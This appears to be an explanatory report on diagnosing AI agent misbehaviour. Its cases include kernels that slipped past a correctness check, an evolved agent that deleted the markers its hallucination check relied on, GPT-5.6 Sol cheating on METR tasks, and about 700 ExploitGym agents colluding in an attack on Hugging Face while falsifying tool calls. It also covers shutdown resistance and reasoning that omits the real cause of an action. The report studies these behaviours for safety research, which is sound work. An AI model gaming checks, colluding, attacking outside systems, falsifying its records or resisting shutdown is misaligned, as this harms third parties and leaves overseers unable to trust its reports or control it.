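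Another view groups programs by the similarity of their descriptions and recorded reasoning, which helps users see which strategies a run has tried. It could mislead users who are looking for exploits, because two programs with the same stated idea will be grouped together even if only one of them cheats. Users can switch to comparing the code itself, which is safer when they doubt the descriptions.

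In a week-long demonstration, the user, a member of the research team, suspected that the best programs were leaving some of their allowed time unused. Their records showed that the longest run took 20 seconds, although the limit was 50. He asked the language model for a version that kept searching until just before the limit, and the score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. The running times were good evidence of unused time, but the small gain in one new program is weaker evidence that this had limited the score.

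Twelve people used both EvoMaestro and ShinkaEvolve's older interface. On a seven-point scale, they rated their ability to understand a run at an average of 6.20 with EvoMaestro and 4.65 with the older interface. They also reported a lower mental workload with EvoMaestro. Their tasks included spotting weaknesses in the evaluation, but the comparison uses only their own ratings and comments, so it cannot show that EvoMaestro helps people catch more exploits.

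### The CUDA Engineer's speed-ups

Sakana AI, the company behind ShinkaEvolve, had already seen an evaluator fail badly with an earlier system. In February 2025, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented a system for producing CUDA kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculation on Nvidia's graphics chips. The system started from code written in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and evolved faster versions. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over plain PyTorch (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

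Sakana published the kernels, but outsiders who ran them could not reproduce the claimed gains. TechCrunch reported that one user had measured a threefold slowdown. Two days after the report's date, Sakana posted a statement, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces. It credits readers, naming the user main_horse, with tests that revealed the problem. The system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in "a number of cases" let a kernel avoid the correctness check.

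Sakana said that it had strengthened its evaluation program and would revise the paper and its results. The admission leaves little doubt about the flaw, but the phrase "a number of cases" leaves unclear how many of the published speed-ups depended on it.

The outsiders could test a kernel without first understanding it. An exploit that depends on one evaluation program will probably fail in an independently written one, so running the kernel in a second program is a quick check. This can show that a score is wrong even when the code looks reasonable, and reading the code and the evaluator can then show why.

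*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies a similar check to thousands of runs, using three language models and five agent designs. The agents improve kernels and other algorithms using a visible score, while the researchers hold back a separate set of tasks. If the visible score rises but the score on the held-back tasks does not, something has gone wrong, even if nobody has identified the cause. The gap alone does not show whether the program exploits the scoring or has become too specialised for the visible tasks.

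Comparing results across benchmarks can raise the same suspicion. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how one of the company's models gained 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, and reached about 64%. That would have put it at the top of the public ranking, above much larger models. Its results on other benchmarks had not jumped, so the team suspected an exploit and soon found one.

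### The agent that removed the markers

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved coding agents that edit their own code. Each agent combines a fixed-weight language model with a program that gives the model instructions and tools. A parent agent examines its own test logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its program. An archive keeps the agents that can still edit code, and the researchers recorded the changes along each line of descent.

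One experiment was meant to fix a fault in which the language model, when it had a long history to read, sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call and its result as text without calling the tool. In one log, the model said it had run six tests and all had passed, when it had run none.

To detect this, the researchers' code added special markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the model imitated a tool call, it would tend to copy the markers into its own text, where a checking program could find them. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2 points on each, the first for avoiding imitated tool calls and the second for using real tools throughout.

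After 150 rounds, agent 114 had a perfect average of 2.0. Only two modifications separated it from the original agent. The researchers inspected the second and found that it had removed the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The checking program then had nothing to find, although the model could still invent tool calls.

A comment in the new code, "Use structured format instead of text markers", makes the edit look like harmless tidying of the log. The code shows clearly how the edit raised the score, but not whether the language model intended to defeat the check or rewrote the log without considering the effect. Restoring the markers and rescoring agent 114 would confirm the diagnosis but would not reveal the model's intent.

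The runner-up, agent 96, scored 1.67, and Zhang and colleagues found no such trick in its code. Its ancestors first improved the records of tool use, then tried several remedies, such as deleting a tool call from the model's text if it was missing from the records. The model can still invent calls, but deleting them can keep the false results from misleading it in later steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that agent 96 solves the problem only to some extent.

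The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents before this run, because agents that could read it gamed the score more often. This evidently did not remove the risk. The exploit was quick to explain from the written record because there were only two modifications to read.

In the project's main experiment, on general coding ability, transfer to other tasks provides evidence against gaming. Agents evolved on SWE-bench, a set of Python repair tasks, improved from 20% to 50% on that benchmark. The best of them also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several languages not used in its evolution, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. A trick specific to SWE-bench would have been unlikely to produce the gain on Polyglot.

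### Runs that evaluators judge to be cheating

Many language-model agents leave no evolved program behind, so the main evidence of what they did is the transcript, a step-by-step record of an agent's messages, written reasoning, tool calls and results. It is the counterpart of a robot's video, but it also includes what the agent wrote about its own actions.

Evaluators have to decide how to classify each run, and that decision can greatly change the result. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, measured the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half of the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, and it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

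Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 12 hours. It solves three properly, fails three and cheats on four. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 30% and a time horizon that is probably below 12 hours. Counting it as success gives 70% and a longer horizon. Excluding the four cheating runs leaves three successes out of six, or 50%. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol varied in the same way.

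| Treatment of runs judged to be cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving out the disputed runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. It also inflates the estimate if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck, because the discarded runs would mostly have been failures. Counting them as failures could make the estimate too low, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. The transcript of a cheating run cannot show what would have happened without the loophole, so evaluators would have to close it and run the task again to find out.

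METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. That comparison holds only under the usual rule for cheating, which affects a model's score much more if the model cheats often.

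### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately began exchanging messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI's premises trying to work out what the agents had done and why (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

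OpenAI gave the investigators 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files. Their other main source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, that included the agents' written reasoning.

At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. To estimate how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 48%. Even so, most of the relevant activity was probably missing. A larger check by OpenAI later put the share at about 30%.

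OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board and provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and linked another six to an agent or its script. They concluded that the final set contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The fuller records also showed that PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing on the board, was part of some agents' names, usually those of agents that assigned work to many others. The investigators had thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

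Written reasoning was especially useful for explaining why the agents kept looking for ways to influence the scoring when they already had answers that could have earned a pass. Their actions alone would have been puzzling, but their transcripts show that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained those answers. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the explanation depends on a false belief that nobody could have seen in the outcome.

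To study motives, the investigators had a language model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new recruits. The model could assign several motives to each agent.

| Motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
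| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand the scorer rather than to steal answers. The table gives this only slight support, because 97 and 89 are so close. A second classification supports it more strongly, naming understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents and finding solutions or other runs for about 30%. The investigators say that these two motives were often hard to separate and that they had no time to check the classifications in detail. All 100 agents also joined within the same hour, when many others were already joining the attack, so they may not represent the ones that started it.

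The investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which made mistakes they did not notice for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once described a plainly deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models in the incident, accounting for about 5% of the agents, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

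At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they acknowledge that more skilful falsification would be harder to detect. Their counts also depended on the criteria they chose. One search found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in altering their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave about 50%.

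The most serious limit on the diagnosis is that the investigators could not experiment on the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. Otherwise they could have put agents in the same position, told some of them exactly how the scoring worked and seen whether those agents still joined the attack. An estimated 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's targets cannot be broken into in the intended way, and the transcripts suggest that this drove agents to look for ways to cheat. The investigators could not test this either, which would have required running the model on only solvable tasks.

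The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants such inquiries to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced it, and estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they mark in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one reader called the terms of access "extremely restrictive".

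### Testing a motive by changing the instructions

A smaller case shows what an experiment can add to reading transcripts. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit group, gave language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down. It had instructed the models to allow the shutdown, but some prevented it. This behaviour can look like self-preservation.

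Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind considered another explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown, and may have prioritised the first. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning suggested this, since it was about completing the task. The researchers then changed the prompt to say that allowing the shutdown took priority over everything else. With this change, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied every time.

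This is good evidence that the conflict between instructions caused most of the resistance in that set-up. A strong drive for self-preservation should have produced resistance even with the clearer wording, but a weak one might not have, because a model could prefer to keep running and still obey an explicit order. The strength of the evidence from a model complying "every time" also depends on the number of trials. If a model complies in all of 100 runs, the true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 3%.

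The explanation may not cover every model and prompt. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade report that several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when explicitly told not to. How often they did so depended on how clearly and strongly the prompt stated the instruction, which fits Rajamanoharan and Nanda's account. It also depended on how far the prompt suggested self-preservation, which could mean that the models have some tendency toward self-preservation or that the wording led them to act out a familiar story about machines.

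### When written reasoning leaves out the cause

An agent's written reasoning can omit what decided an action, even though it looks like a direct account of the agent's motives. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to the answer. In cases where adding the hint made the model switch to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's 39%.

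The researchers also trained models in environments with a planted exploit. The models learned to use it on more than 99% of the questions, but in most of the environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. An investigator who searched those transcripts for admissions would have found almost none, though the scores and answers would have revealed the exploit.

These tests used hints that a model could follow without working anything out. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) used hints that were too complicated to follow without written working. When models used these hints, their reasoning almost always showed it. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence for actions that require many explicit steps than for quick choices. Both studies used models from 2025, and the proportions may differ for later models.

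The attack on Hugging Face took days of planning and calculation, so it is the kind of action for which written reasoning should be most informative. Wijk and colleagues also searched for agents that planned to manipulate their own reasoning to fool the scorer. They found none, although many agents wanted to alter the record of their actions. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR approves of OpenAI's practice of not training models against their written reasoning, because such training could encourage them to hide their intentions.

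An investigator with access to the model can test whether a particular thought affected the agent's action. Suppose an agent writes "the scorer only checks the file size" and then pads a file with zeros. The investigator can restore the transcript to the point just before the action and let the model continue 50 times with that sentence and 50 times without it. If the model pads the file in 45 runs with the sentence and in four without it, the sentence had a large effect. If it pads the file in 45 runs either way, something else in the transcript or the model was enough to produce the action.

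### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Long transcripts also make it hard to find where a run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failed-task records from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. For each failure, people marked the agent responsible and the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed. The researchers then asked language models to find both.

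The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. In a record of 50 steps, a random guess would be right 2% of the time, so 14.2% may be well above chance, but an investigator relying on these results would still look at the wrong step in about six cases out of seven.

Later methods have done better by making the model reason about alternatives. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) prompts it to guess the hidden cause of an error, propose a correction and predict whether the task would then succeed. This raised accuracy in identifying the step where the error occurred from about 12% to 29% on Who&When's records from hand-built systems, and from about 17% to 47% on records from automatically generated systems. However, the method doesn't run the corrected version, so the model's prediction may be wrong.

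*AgenTracer* (2025) trained a smaller model to find errors, using reruns to label the training data. The researchers corrected a step in a failed run, let the agents continue, and checked whether they now succeeded. They also inserted errors into successful runs, so they knew where the fault was. On Who&When, the trained model beat much larger general-purpose models by up to 18%.

An investigator who suspects a step can correct it and rerun the agent from that point. Because language models often act differently on each run, the investigator also needs to rerun the agent from the same point without the correction. If 12 of 20 runs succeed with the correction and 11 of 20 succeed without it, there is little evidence that the step caused the failure.
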